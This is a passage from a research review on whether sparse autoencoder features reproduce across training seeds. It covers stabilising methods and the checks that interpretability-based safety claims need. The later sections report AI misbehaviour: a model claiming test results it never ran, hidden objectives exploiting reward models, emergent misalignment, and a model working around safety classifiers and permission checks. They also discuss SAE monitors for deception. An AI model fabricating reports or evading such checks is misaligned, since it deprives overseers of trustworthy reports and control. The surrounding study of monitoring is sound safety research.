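Few studies test whether a conclusion about a model holds with a second dictionary seed, but benchmark scores give some indirect evidence. Nelson and colleagues compared four SAE designs on Pythia-160M whose code overlap between seeds ranged from 0.38 to 0.63. All four designs detected concepts from a few features with nearly the same accuracy (0.906 to 0.909). Their scores for removing a misleading clue from a classifier varied more (0.29 to 0.38), but the design with the most consistent codes did not score highest.

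Detection scores can stay the same across seeds because the test selects the best features anew in each dictionary. A few SAE features may therefore be enough to detect a concept with every seed, even if the features themselves differ. A conclusion about one particular feature is much less likely to hold with another seed, since most of the features that Paulo and Belrose found in Llama 3 8B were not shared between runs with different seeds.

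In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) report a conclusion that seems to survive such changes. They trained three small neural networks to solve each of six physics equations, including the one for heat flow, and trained three SAEs with different seeds on each network. Only about 1.5 percent of features matched between SAE seeds at a cosine above 0.7. The average matched cosine was 0.35, not much above the 0.31 that the chance formula gives for 512 features in 128 dimensions.

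Patil and colleagues then removed single features from the network's hidden state and measured where the solution changed. The effects were concentrated, with 80 percent of the change falling within 32 percent of the domain on average, compared with 59 percent for principal components, the main directions of variation in the data. They report that this concentration is stable and conclude that it belongs to the network and not to any particular dictionary.

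But the two results come from different comparisons, because Patil and colleagues found that the features were unstable when they changed the SAE's seed and that the concentration was stable when they changed the network's seed. They intervened using only the first of the three SAEs, so they didn't test whether the result holds for the other two. The stability across networks is also uncertain. In the text, they report a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but their main results list spreads of 0.11 to 0.33, which also include differences between physical quantities.

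Patil and colleagues compared features that track a physical quantity with controls of similar average strength that don't. By their own definition of concentration, the tracking features had less concentrated effects than the controls on four of the six equations. Concentration may therefore be common to most features of these SAEs. If so, it could easily be stable across seeds without supporting any claim about what a particular feature represents.

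Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, check whether features are accidents of a single run by comparing SAE dictionaries of different widths, trained on a model that writes chemical structures as text. In early layers, the cosine similarity between a feature and its closest match in a dictionary four times as wide or a quarter as wide averaged above 0.92. Agreement was lower in deeper layers. This is evidence that the early features don't depend on one training run, but it doesn't show whether the paper's steering and prediction results, which used SAE features, would hold with another dictionary.

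Circuits, which explain a behavior through several features working together, are harder to reproduce than single features. If a circuit has ten features and each independently has a 95 percent chance of reappearing, the minimum for a stable feature, all ten reappear in about 60 percent of other runs. If each has a 75 percent chance, the average in the GPT-2 dictionaries, all ten reappear in only about 6 percent. Even if all ten directions reappear, the other run's SAE may not activate them on the same inputs.

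A more direct test would compare what matched features do. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous benchmark, under review in 2026, that removes matched features in both runs and compares the effects. It also substitutes one feature for the other.

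## Training methods that make runs agree, and their costs

If every seed produced the same dictionary, a circuit found with one SAE would carry over to the next. Researchers have tried to make dictionaries more consistent across seeds by adding terms to the training objective, computing codes more carefully, tying features to fixed reference directions, and combining several runs. Most of these methods worsen reconstruction or leave fewer usable features. Some also raise agreement scores without providing new evidence about the model.

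### Changing the objective

One simple change is to penalize large weights. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights to the loss. The decoder directions always have length one, so the penalty shrinks only the encoder. In TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on Pythia-70M with three seeds, the penalty raised the proportion of live features shared between seeds from under 2 percent to about 35 percent.

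However, the penalty left most of the dictionary's features dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 surviving at k = 40. The shared fraction rose from 2 percent of the full dictionary (about 330 features) to 35 percent of the survivors (about 600), so the number of shared features may have less than doubled. The paper's explanation is that the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary. An ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features might learn much the same ones, but the paper leaves that comparison to future work. The unpenalized SAEs also agreed unusually little, with an average best cosine of at most 0.32, whereas Song and colleagues measured about 0.8 for TopK SAEs on the larger Pythia-160M.

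The penalty may have made features more useful for steering, but the evidence is weak. A language model judged 6.3 percent of steering attempts successful without the penalty and 13.0 percent with it. All 300 features sampled without the penalty received a valid explanation, but only 185 of the 300 sampled with it did, and the 13.0 percent covers only those 185. If the other 115 all counted as failures, the rate with the penalty would be 8.0 percent, and the difference from 6.3 percent could easily be due to chance.

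Nelson and colleagues instead penalize overlap between features, because their near-identifiability theorem requires features that remain distinguishable when they are active together. For each activation, their isometry penalty takes the 2k features with the largest encoder outputs and adds up the squared cosines between them. They apply it to an SAE that allows negative strengths, and then add the multistep encoder from their synthetic experiments. The table shows the results on Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and 40 active at a time:

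| Design | Squared error | Dictionary agreement (PW-MCC) | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Multistep encoder added | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The gain comes from allowing negative strengths, and the isometry penalty reverses part of it. However, when a separate sparse-coding algorithm computed the codes, the penalty raised the overlap between runs from 0.398 to 0.472, so the dictionary itself determined more clearly which features should be active. The penalty didn't improve overlap with the SAE's own encoder on Pythia, but on DINOv2 it raised that overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

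Allowing negative strengths increased the error on Pythia by about 7 percent. It may also make features harder to interpret, since a feature could respond to one thing when positive and another when negative.

A third change to the objective gives the features an order. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, train the first feature to reconstruct as much as it can alone, then the first two together, and so on through the dictionary. Matryoshka SAEs, an earlier design, do this for only a handful of dictionary sizes. Ordering the features can remove their freedom to rotate. Where two features could otherwise point anywhere in a plane without changing the full reconstruction, the first now reconstructs the most by pointing along the direction in which the data vary most.

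On synthetic data with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, ordered SAEs did better than ordinary TopK SAEs in both agreement between seeds (0.664 against 0.572) and recovery of the true features (0.814 against 0.479). If the errors in different runs were unrelated, we would expect agreement to be about the square of recovery. That is 0.66 for the ordered SAEs, close to their measured agreement, but only 0.23 for the ordinary ones, far below theirs. Chance matches account for some of the ordinary runs' extra agreement, but those runs must also share many of the same wrong directions.

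The advantage of ordered SAEs is less clear in other tests. In a second synthetic test, based on the experiments of Song and colleagues, they agreed across runs about as well as other designs and had higher reconstruction error. On Gemma 2 2B, with a dictionary of 4,096 features, roughly the first thousand agreed better than those of a Matryoshka SAE, but agreement over the whole dictionary was lower and reconstruction was slightly worse.

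The ordered loss can fail to recover the true dictionary even if the spark condition holds and strengths are never negative, although Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that recovery is exact under those conditions. Suppose two equally common true features point 50 degrees apart, each activation contains one of them at strength 1, and the SAE can use only one feature at a time. Suppose also that the loss gives equal weight to the error with the first feature alone and the error with both. The true dictionary then has an average squared error of 0.25, because the first feature alone misses half of the activations completely. A single feature halfway between the two reconstructs both roughly, which lowers the error to 0.18. Every run that reached the minimum would therefore agree on a direction that isn't a true feature.

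### Changing the encoder

On Pythia, the multistep encoder reduced the squared error by 17 percent compared with the same SAE without it, but its runs agreed less than those of a standard TopK SAE on both measures. Training took about five hours instead of four. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the remaining obstacle is optimization, since the encoder can produce accurate codes. The extra weights may also contribute, because they give runs more ways to differ. With 4,096 features, the matrix that connects one encoding step to the next has 16.8 million entries, over five times as many as the ordinary encoder matrix.

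*Beyond SAEs*, from October 2026, removes the learned encoder altogether. Its method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), repeats three steps:

1. With the dictionary fixed, find the non-negative code that minimizes the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, separately for each activation.
2. Keep the same active features, but recalculate their strengths without the penalty, which had made them too small.
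3. With the codes fixed, update the dictionary to reduce the error, and push apart features that are very similar and active on the same activation.

The first step is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The seed can affect the codes only through the dictionary, whereas in an ordinary SAE the seed also affects the encoder's weights.

Dictionary agreement averaged 0.84 across two vision models and two language models, three widths and three sparsity levels. Code agreement, measured as the correlation between the strengths of matched features, averaged 0.78. These figures are 17.6 and 35.9 percent higher than the average of six other SAE designs. They are only 1.9 and 13.3 percent higher than the best of the six on each measure, so the method's main advantage is in code agreement.

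The matching-pursuit SAE of *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) came closest on dictionary agreement. It selects the feature that best fits the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats on what is left. Its codes agreed much less between seeds, possibly because one different choice early on changes what every later step has to explain.

*Beyond SAEs* also tests the parts of ConSDL separately. These are the results for Pythia-160M with 12,288 features, about 110 of them active:

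| Version | Explained variance | Dictionary agreement | Code agreement | Dead features | Duplicate features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding only | 69% | 0.29 | 0.17 | 9,767 | 2,144 |
| Strengths recalculated | 92% | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0 | 3,191 |
| Similar features also pushed apart | 93% | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |

A quarter of the features in the version with the highest agreement are duplicates, so it isn't the best one. Duplicates raise average agreement when they copy features the runs already share. Suppose each run has ten features, five of which match at a cosine of 1 and five at 0.5, so the average is 0.75. If three of the poorly matched features in each run become copies of a well-matched one, the average rises to 0.9, but the runs still share only five directions. On the vision model CLIP, removing 5,563 of 5,564 duplicates lowered dictionary agreement from 0.85 to 0.78.

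ConSDL takes more computation to train because it solves an optimization problem for every activation. The tests cover only models with 768-dimensional activations, so it is unclear whether the gains would hold for models with billions of parameters.

### Tying features to fixed references

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) introduced the archetypal SAEs mentioned earlier, whose decoder directions are weighted averages of real activations. A relaxed version allows small deviations from these averages and reconstructs about as well as a standard SAE. In tests on vision models, archetypal SAEs agreed across runs about as well as classical dictionary learning methods, while standard TopK SAEs on DINOv2 had an agreement score of only about 0.5.

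Two later results weaken this comparison. Brzozowski and Chung traced the archetypal advantage to a shared starting decoder. The TopK score of 0.5 is also low, since Nelson and colleagues measured 0.84 on a DINOv2 model with their own training recipe. Archetypal SAEs may also work less well on language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues couldn't get competitive reconstruction from them on text.

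In feature anchoring, Tang and colleagues choose some directions in advance and penalize the squared distance between these anchors and an equal number of encoder rows and decoder columns. The remaining features train as usual. On their synthetic benchmark, anchoring raised a TopK SAE's recovery of the true features that were not anchors from 84.9 to 87.6 percent. Tang and colleagues don't report agreement between seeds.

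Real models have no list of true features to use as anchors, so for CLIP, Tang and colleagues used the average activations of 30 ImageNet classes. They scored the SAE by how well it matched class averages like these. The average best cosine similarity rose from 0.52 to 0.85, a much larger gain than on synthetic data. But the averages for two dog breeds are probably similar, so the anchors could match many other classes without the SAE learning anything new. Scoring the 30 anchors alone would show how much of the gain comes from them.

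### Combining several runs

Gerasimov and colleagues build a new dictionary from features that recur across runs. They collect the decoder directions from several GPT-2 SAEs, discard any that has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one already in the pool, and estimate how often each remaining feature reappears. They start a new SAE from the 16,384 features that recur most often and train it on about 2 million tokens. The new SAE explains about as much variance as a standard one and has far fewer unstable features.

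Four source runs were enough to fill most of the dictionary with features that recur often, but this still means training several SAEs to get one. Selecting by recurrence can also exclude rare features that matter for a particular question. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the least recurrent features, it reconstructed worse than a randomly initialized SAE trained on the same 2 million tokens, so most of the features that selection removes are of little use for average reconstruction.

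Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, keep every feature. In their naive bagging method, J SAEs with different initial weights reconstruct the same activation, and the final output is the average:

ĥ = (1/J)(ĥ₁ + ĥ₂ + … + ĥ_J).

Averaging J SAEs reduces the part of the error that varies between runs, by a factor of J if those errors are independent, but not the error that all runs share. The averaged SAEs are in effect one dictionary with J times as many features, including near-copies, and J times as many active at once. The second method, boosting, trains SAEs in sequence, each on the error that the earlier ones leave.

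An ensemble should contain more of another run's features simply because it is larger. In the Pythia runs of Paulo and Belrose, the share of features with a match rose from 42 percent with one other run to about 65 percent with eight. So an ensemble can reduce the risk of missing a feature, but it doesn't make its members more stable.

### The trade-off with reconstruction

Higher agreement between runs often comes with worse reconstruction, as it did for the ReLU and TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and for Nelson and colleagues' multistep encoder on Pythia.

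Gerasimov and colleagues tested the trade-off directly by changing how the loss weights the reconstruction error r = ĥ − h. They minimized

rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and λ is a small constant. At α = 0 this is the usual squared error. As α rises towards 1, errors count for more in directions where activations vary little. Unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, so they might lie in directions that the usual loss neglects. Raising α did reduce instability, but explained variance fell substantially.

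A rise in agreement between runs means little unless reconstruction stays about the same, because dictionaries may become more consistent partly by leaving out what is hard to learn, as suggested earlier for ReLU SAEs.

The pooled dictionary and ConSDL both seem to avoid most of the trade-off. Both need extra computation, because pooling requires training several SAEs and ConSDL optimizes every code. Gerasimov and colleagues limit their claim to pooling, and don't conclude that a single training run could be equally stable without worse reconstruction.

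### Forced agreement is not evidence

Agreement between runs is informative only to the extent that they could have disagreed. Two runs that use a dictionary fixed in advance, for example, agree perfectly whatever the model has learned. Suppose that, with independent starts, a feature reflecting real structure in the model has a 90 percent chance of reappearing and an arbitrary one has a 10 percent chance. A match then multiplies the odds that the feature is real by nine. If a shared anchor raises these chances to 95 and 90 percent, a match multiplies the odds by only 1.06, because arbitrary features now reappear almost as often as real ones.

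This applies most clearly to runs that share an initial decoder or a set of anchors. If two runs contain a feature for a dog breed because a researcher supplied that direction to both, the match reflects the researcher's choice. Only the features without anchors could provide evidence, and Tang and colleagues rightly score only those in their synthetic test.

With weight penalties and ordered losses, by contrast, the runs can still start from independent weights, so any agreement must come from the data and the objective together. But the objective may account for most of the agreement. Principal component analysis gives the same directions every time when the variances along them differ, yet those directions need not match any concept the model uses. The merged feature in the 50-degree example is reproducible for the same reason.

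When a dictionary pools features from several runs, a feature's appearance in most of those runs is evidence that it doesn't depend on the seed, as long as the runs started independently. The stability of the finished dictionary adds little evidence, since its features were chosen for stability. A better test of the method would be to build two pools from separate sets of runs and compare the resulting dictionaries.

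Because agreement can mislead in these ways, stabilizing methods also need tests that don't rely on it. ConSDL has the strongest result on data with known features. *Beyond SAEs* tested it on 16 kinds of synthetic data in 768 dimensions, and it recovered both the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly on all of them. When every feature was equally common, a standard TopK SAE's average cosine with the true features fell from 0.98 to 0.18 as the number of true features rose from 3,072 to 12,288. But these data are non-negative sparse sums, as ConSDL assumes, and its agreement between runs on real models is lower than its recovery of the synthetic features.

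Fel and colleagues also tested whether an archetypal SAE's dictionary contains the directions that a classifier uses and whether it can separate artificial mixtures of images. They report that the relaxed version produced more structured representations than standard SAEs. The weight-penalty study used steering, explanations and standard benchmarks as its tests.

On downstream tasks, the more consistent SAEs perform about as well as ordinary ones. The pooled GPT-2 dictionary scored slightly higher than a standard TopK SAE at detecting concepts from a single feature (0.673 against 0.656) and on automated explanations (0.850 against 0.818). It scored slightly worse on two tests that remove features to change what a classifier can detect (0.258 against 0.269, and 0.090 against 0.107). When detecting concepts from five features, ConSDL scored slightly lower than TopK on Pythia-160M (0.78 against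 0.80) and slightly higher on CLIP (0.55 against 0.53).

Of Nelson and colleagues' designs, the one with the most consistent codes didn't score highest. Adding the isometry penalty to it lowered agreement between seeds but improved its scores for detecting concepts, removing a misleading clue, and changing one concept without affecting others. More agreement hasn't reliably made features more useful on these benchmarks.

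## What stability checks a safety claim needs

Benchmarks average over many features and inputs, but a safety claim usually concerns one behavior of one model. A laboratory might claim that its model has a feature for deception, that it has no such feature, that suppressing the feature prevents lies, or that the feature can detect lies. Changing the dictionary's training seed could undermine some of these claims much more than others, so each needs its own checks.

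### Safety claims from 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* on Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a Claude-based investigator that looked for places where the model's internal state differed from what the model wrote. The investigator used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) rather than an SAE, a method introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). In an NLA, one language model describes an activation in words, another rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. An NLA has no dictionary, but a second training run could still produce a different description of the same activation.

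In one case, Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that its second version won decisively in test runs. It had no way to run code, so the transcript alone proves the report false. The NLA's descriptions of the activations at that point included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment", which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model knew it was fabricating. That interpretation depends on the NLA, and Anthropic does not report repeating the analysis with a second NLA.

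Retraining with a new seed would be a weaker test for an NLA than for an SAE. Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study, so two NLAs might agree partly because they share their initial weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead checked their findings on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt.

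Anthropic also experimented with SAE features in its alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, and used them again for its *System Card* (April 2026) on Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods in that card, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, with features labeled "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". According to *Section 4b* of the same summary, an automated pipeline used features for deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and other concepts to monitor transcripts sampled during training.

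OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) makes several claims about a single feature. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. The researchers looked for SAE features that became more active after such fine-tuning and linked several to "misaligned personas". The toxic persona feature had the strongest effect. Adding its direction to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a fine-tuned model's activations reduced them. The feature also helped predict which models would misbehave.

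These results seem to come from one dictionary, with no repeat under another seed. Even without a repeat, the steering result shows that this direction affects behavior. But the feature had the strongest effect only among the features in that dictionary. A dictionary trained with another seed might contain a stronger one or divide the persona among several features.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective: exploiting known errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Their methods included SAE features, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behavior. The study doesn't seem to include a repeat with another dictionary seed, but the teams' conclusion doesn't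 depend on one, because Marks and colleagues already knew the objective. A repeat would show how reliably an SAE leads auditors to the objective.

### How the seed threatens each claim

When researchers say a model has a feature for deception, they may mean only that some direction is active on deceptive text, which they can check on new text with the SAE they already have. More often, they mean that the model represents deception as a single concept, and then the seed matters. If SAEs trained with other seeds divide the same text among features for flattery, concealment and false promises, the original feature may be just one of several possible groupings.

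Some safety claims concern a particular moment. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that interpretability analyses indicate Claude Mythos 5 is aware, while taking some actions, that they are transgressive. If such a claim rests on an SAE feature, another SAE must both contain a similar feature and activate it at the same moment. Checking the second condition requires measuring code agreement.

Seed dependence most weakens claims that a model lacks a feature. In Paulo and Belrose's Pythia runs, about a third of each run's features appeared in no other run, so failing to find a feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

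One of the central claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is also about absence: severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. The alignment assessment is only one of four arguments supporting this claim. The others draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and the training process of the models in question. Using several kinds of evidence seems right, because a search through features can't establish such a claim alone. For example, the NLA analysis of Mythos 5.1 covered transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged, so it couldn't reveal problems in transcripts that looked harmless.

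Researchers can test a causal claim directly by adding or removing the feature's direction, measuring the change in behavior, and comparing it with the effect of other directions of the same length. A real effect doesn't depend on whether other runs find the feature. A negative result is less secure. If a model lies just as often after researchers remove its deception feature, other features may still be causing it to lie, perhaps including some that only another run would find.

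An internal readout can't replace such an intervention. A judge model rated how strongly internal readouts from Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. It gave 43 percent of audit transcripts a score of 6 or more out of 10, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

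The increase of 8 percentage points could also come partly from the tools. If they include NLAs, each model needs its own, because an NLA starts from copies of the model it describes. Scoring the same transcripts with a second NLA would show how much the percentage varies when the model stays the same.

Claims about monitors depend least on the seed. A trained SAE is a fixed function, so its detection rate on new transcripts doesn't depend on what other seeds would have learned. A laboratory that trains a new SAE, for instance after updating the model, must measure the detection rate again. If researchers train five SAEs with different seeds and keep the best monitor, they need fresh transcripts to measure its performance, because its original score may be partly due to luck.

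Seed differences can help a monitor. If two SAEs trained with different seeds each catch 80 percent of bad transcripts and their misses are independent, flagging every transcript that either one catches raises the detection rate to 96 percent, but it can also produce up to twice as many false alarms.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a feature found in one run reappears in all of n new runs. If its reappearance probability is p, this happens with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to 0.05 and solving for p gives the lowest value that the result supports at 95 percent confidence:

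p = 0.05^(1/n).

If a feature appears in three out of three training runs with different seeds, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its probability of appearing in a new run is only 0.37. To raise that bound to 0.95, the threshold for a stable feature, the feature must appear in 59 out of 59 runs. If it is missing from one run, it must appear in 92 out of 93.

For claims of absence, the relevant number is the chance that at least one of n runs finds a feature that each run finds with probability p. This is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ:

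| Runs | Lowest p supported if all runs find the feature | Chance that at least one run finds it, p = 0.3 | Same, p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 | 66% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.55 | 83% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.74 | 97% | 40% |
| 29 | 0.90 | over 99.9% | 77% |
| 59 | 0.95 | over 99.9% | 95% |

A feature with a 30 percent chance of appearing in any one run will probably appear in at least one of five runs. But if ten such features are relevant to a safety question, and they appear independently, the chance that five runs find all ten is only 16 percent. A feature that appears in none of the five runs could still have up to a 45 percent chance of appearing in any one run, at 95 percent confidence.

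These formulas assume independent runs and a feature chosen before anyone looks at the new runs. If a researcher screens 1,000 features that each reappear with probability 0.3, about 27 will pass a three-out-of-three test by luck. Gerasimov and colleagues used 95 comparisons, but even that many leave some uncertainty. A feature with 91 reappearances just qualifies as stable, and that result supports a reappearance probability of at least about 0.91.

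Few laboratories will train 59 large SAEs to check one feature, but a small number of runs is more informative when researchers know how stability varies across the whole dictionary. In the GPT-2 dictionaries with k = 64, about 52 percent of features were stable, and the overall average implies that features that were neither stable nor unstable reappeared about 62 percent of the time. If a randomly chosen feature from such a dictionary reappears in three out of three runs, the chance that it is stable rises from 52 to roughly 80 percent. These proportions vary a lot between models and layers, so researchers would need to measure them for the model in question.

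More runs alone can't show that a model lacks a concept. An SAE may be too narrow to represent the concept, its training text may never contain it, or the model may not store it as a direction. In each case, p is zero for every seed. Researchers can estimate how well a search works by planting something for it to find, as in the audit for hidden objectives. They could plant known hidden behaviors in copies of a model, train several SAEs on each copy, and count how often the search succeeds. A high success rate would support claims of absence for similar behaviors, though a behavior that arose naturally might be harder to find than a planted one.

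### Stability selection and ICASSO

Statisticians faced a similar problem long before SAEs. Methods that choose a few relevant variables from a large set often choose different ones when the data change slightly. In *Stability Selection* (2010), Meinshausen and Bühlmann run such a method on many random halves of the data and keep only the variables that it selects in a large share of them. If there are m candidate variables, the method selects q of them on average, and the required share is π, then the expected number of irrelevant variables kept is at most

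q² / ((2π − 1)m).

If stability selection picks 20 of 1,000 candidate variables in each random half of the data and keeps those picked in at least 90 percent of the halves, the expected number of irrelevant variables it keeps is at most 0.5. This guarantee assumes that irrelevant variables are all equally likely to be selected and that the selection method does no worse than random guessing.

The bound doesn't apply to SAEs, because it needs a fixed list of candidates and each SAE learns its own features. But the design suggests an improvement to SAE studies, many of which change the seed but not the data. A feature can reappear with every seed and still depend on the particular sample of text, so some repeats should change the text too.

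ICASSO, which Himberg and Hyvärinen introduced in 2003, is closer to the SAE problem. It tests the reliability of independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals, such as brain recordings, into their sources. Like an SAE, a common ICA algorithm starts from random numbers and can return different components each time. ICASSO runs the algorithm many times with new starting values, resampled data or both, then groups similar components from all the runs into clusters. Each cluster's score is the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to components outside it, and the most central member represents the cluster.

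For SAEs, a cluster with an average cosine of 0.9 inside and 0.05 outside would score 0.85, while one with 0.5 inside and the same 0.05 outside would score 0.45. Clustering also avoids one-to-one matching's problem with near-copies, because all of them can join the same cluster. Song and colleagues took the correlation measure behind PW-MCC partly from the ICA literature, and the ICA practice of clustering many runs would be just as useful.

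### Checks for each claim

The table matches each claim to the checks it most needs:

| Claim | What another seed could change | Most important checks |
|---|---|---|
| The feature exists | How the dictionary divides the concept | Fresh initializations, random baseline, code agreement, random-model control, subspace comparison |
| No such feature exists | Whether the search finds it | Many runs at several widths, planted behaviors, other methods |
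| Changing the feature changes behavior | The size of the effect, or a negative result | Control directions, repetition of the whole experiment |
| The feature works as a monitor | Performance after retraining | Held-out test for every new SAE, random-model control, comparison with simpler classifiers |

Each training run must start with new random weights in both the encoder and the decoder, so that agreement between runs can't come from a shared start. Researchers should also choose the cosine similarity cut-off before they see the results.

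A random baseline shows how much agreement to expect by chance. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports every stability score alongside the score for random dictionaries on the same measure. The study also treats comparisons between seeds as dependent. Five runs give ten pairs, but each run appears in four of them, so counting the pairs as ten independent results would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The study recommends publishing four results together: reconstruction, decoder matching relative to the random baseline, agreement of activations on held-out data, and a test against known features or a downstream task.

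Researchers should measure code agreement on the text the claim is about. Suppose a deception feature fires on 100 transcripts, and its partner in another run fires on 60 of these and 40 others. The overlap is 60 out of 140, or 43 percent, even if the two features have identical directions. A conclusion about any one of those transcripts would then depend heavily on the run.

A random-model control repeats the analysis on an untrained network, whose features can also have convincing labels. It can test monitors as well as claims that a feature exists. If a deception monitor works almost as well on a random network, it is probably detecting words such as "secret" in the text rather than the model's intentions. The monitor may still be a useful filter, but it provides no special insight into the model's internal state.

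If a feature doesn't reappear in another run, a subspace comparison can show whether the region around it does. Researchers can find the ten directions in the other run that together best reconstruct the feature, and measure how much of its squared length they capture. Ten random directions in 768 dimensions would capture about 1.3 percent. The best ten from a whole dictionary would capture more than that even by chance, so the baseline should apply the same search to random directions. If the result is clearly above that baseline, it supports a claim about the region, but not about one direction within it. Researchers could then try to steer or monitor the model with several features at once.

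Finally, researchers should try to reproduce the result with a new dictionary. They can find the feature that matches the original and test whether it has the same effect, which shows whether the feature carries over. But a safety claim usually requires repeating the whole search, including the choice of feature, to test whether the conclusion holds. For example, if each search finds a different feature that predicts the same misbehavior, the conclusion that the misbehavior is detectable holds even though no single feature is stable.

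A claim that an SAE removed dangerous knowledge needs a repeat experiment more than most claims do. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, unlearning results varied the most across data amounts, SAE designs and sparsity levels. Unlearning suppresses features for a chosen subject to remove the model's knowledge of it. The tests that removed features for one class and measured the effect on others gave nearly the same scores whatever the amount of training data.

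### Should consistency be a requirement?

Paulo and Belrose accept that dictionaries vary. They regard an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, researchers look for useful ways to divide the activation space into categories, which they can divide further. A category can be useful without being the only possible one, so researchers can still make causal claims and build monitors. But they can't treat the dictionary as an inventory, so they can't use a single run to prove that a feature is absent.

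Song, Muhamed and colleagues are more optimistic, though they have moderated their demands. Their 2025 preprint, *Position*, called for consistency to become an "essential evaluation criterion". In the 2026 version, they recommend reporting it as standard in studies that develop, compare or share SAEs. For a one-off study that applies an SAE to a model, they accept that longer training or a wider search over settings may be a better use of the budget. Researchers who don't measure consistency should then state this as a limitation.

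The exception for one-off studies is a poor fit for a laboratory's assessment of a new model, even though the assessment resembles such a study. Song and colleagues argued in the preprint that consistency matters even more when an SAE's training data are private, because outsiders can't validate the features. The same is true when the model is private. Outsiders can't train a second SAE on Mythos Preview, so only Anthropic could run the check.

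Nelson and colleagues set the strictest standard, which is that both the dictionary and the codes should be identifiable. To them this seems a "bare minimum" requirement because people use SAEs for high-stakes purposes such as steering and oversight. They argue that if two runs disagree substantially, they can't both have recovered the same true features. This is a strong objection to claims of having found the model's true features, but a monitor can work without them. The standard would also be hard to meet at present, since even their most consistent design on Pythia-160M reached a code overlap of only 0.63.

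Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAE features were useful for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts (*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, 2025). A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts that weren't in its training data. A single SAE feature did much worse. Classifiers that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompts but generalized less well than the probe. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

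Monitors should be tested against simpler classifiers, because even a perfectly stable feature is of little use if a simpler classifier catches more harmful prompts. Linear probes, which are one such classifier, also largely avoid the seed problem. With a standard loss and a small penalty on the weights, training is a convex problem with a single solution, so every run that converges finds the same classifier.

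But a linear probe needs labeled examples, so it can't find a behavior that nobody has thought of. Finding unexpected behaviors is one of the main reasons to use an SAE, and missing features matter most for that use. Downstream tests on known behaviors don't measure how well an SAE finds unexpected ones.

A single required level of consistency would therefore be too strict for some claims and too weak for others. A monitor with a good held-out detection rate doesn't need a high PW-MCC. For a claim that a feature is absent, even a PW-MCC of 0.8 isn't enough, because PW-MCC is an average and can be high when the one relevant feature is missing from the dictionary. It makes more sense to require repeating the final result for any feature-based claim that affects a release decision, and to measure the consistency of the whole dictionary when the claim depends on what the dictionary contains.

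### Rare features

Gerasimov and colleagues propose using stability across seeds as a practical filter for faithful features. A strict filter could be dangerous for safety work, however, because rarer features tend to be less stable. It might remove the features that respond to serious misbehavior, which may itself be rare. For example, when Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions.

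The objection holds for filters that require a feature to appear in every run. If a feature has a 0.3 probability of appearing in each of five runs, it passes such a filter only 0.24 percent of the time. Keeping any feature that appears at least once raises this to 83 percent, but leaves far more features to inspect. On GPT-2, five TopK runs would contain about 8,000 unstable features, many of them triggered by word fragments.

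Requiring a feature to appear at least twice is a reasonable compromise. A feature with a 0.3 probability of appearing then passes 47 percent of the time, while one with a 0.02 probability passes only 0.4 percent of the time. Because the rule still misses more than half of the features with a 0.3 probability, a search meant to support a claim of absence should also keep features that appear only once.

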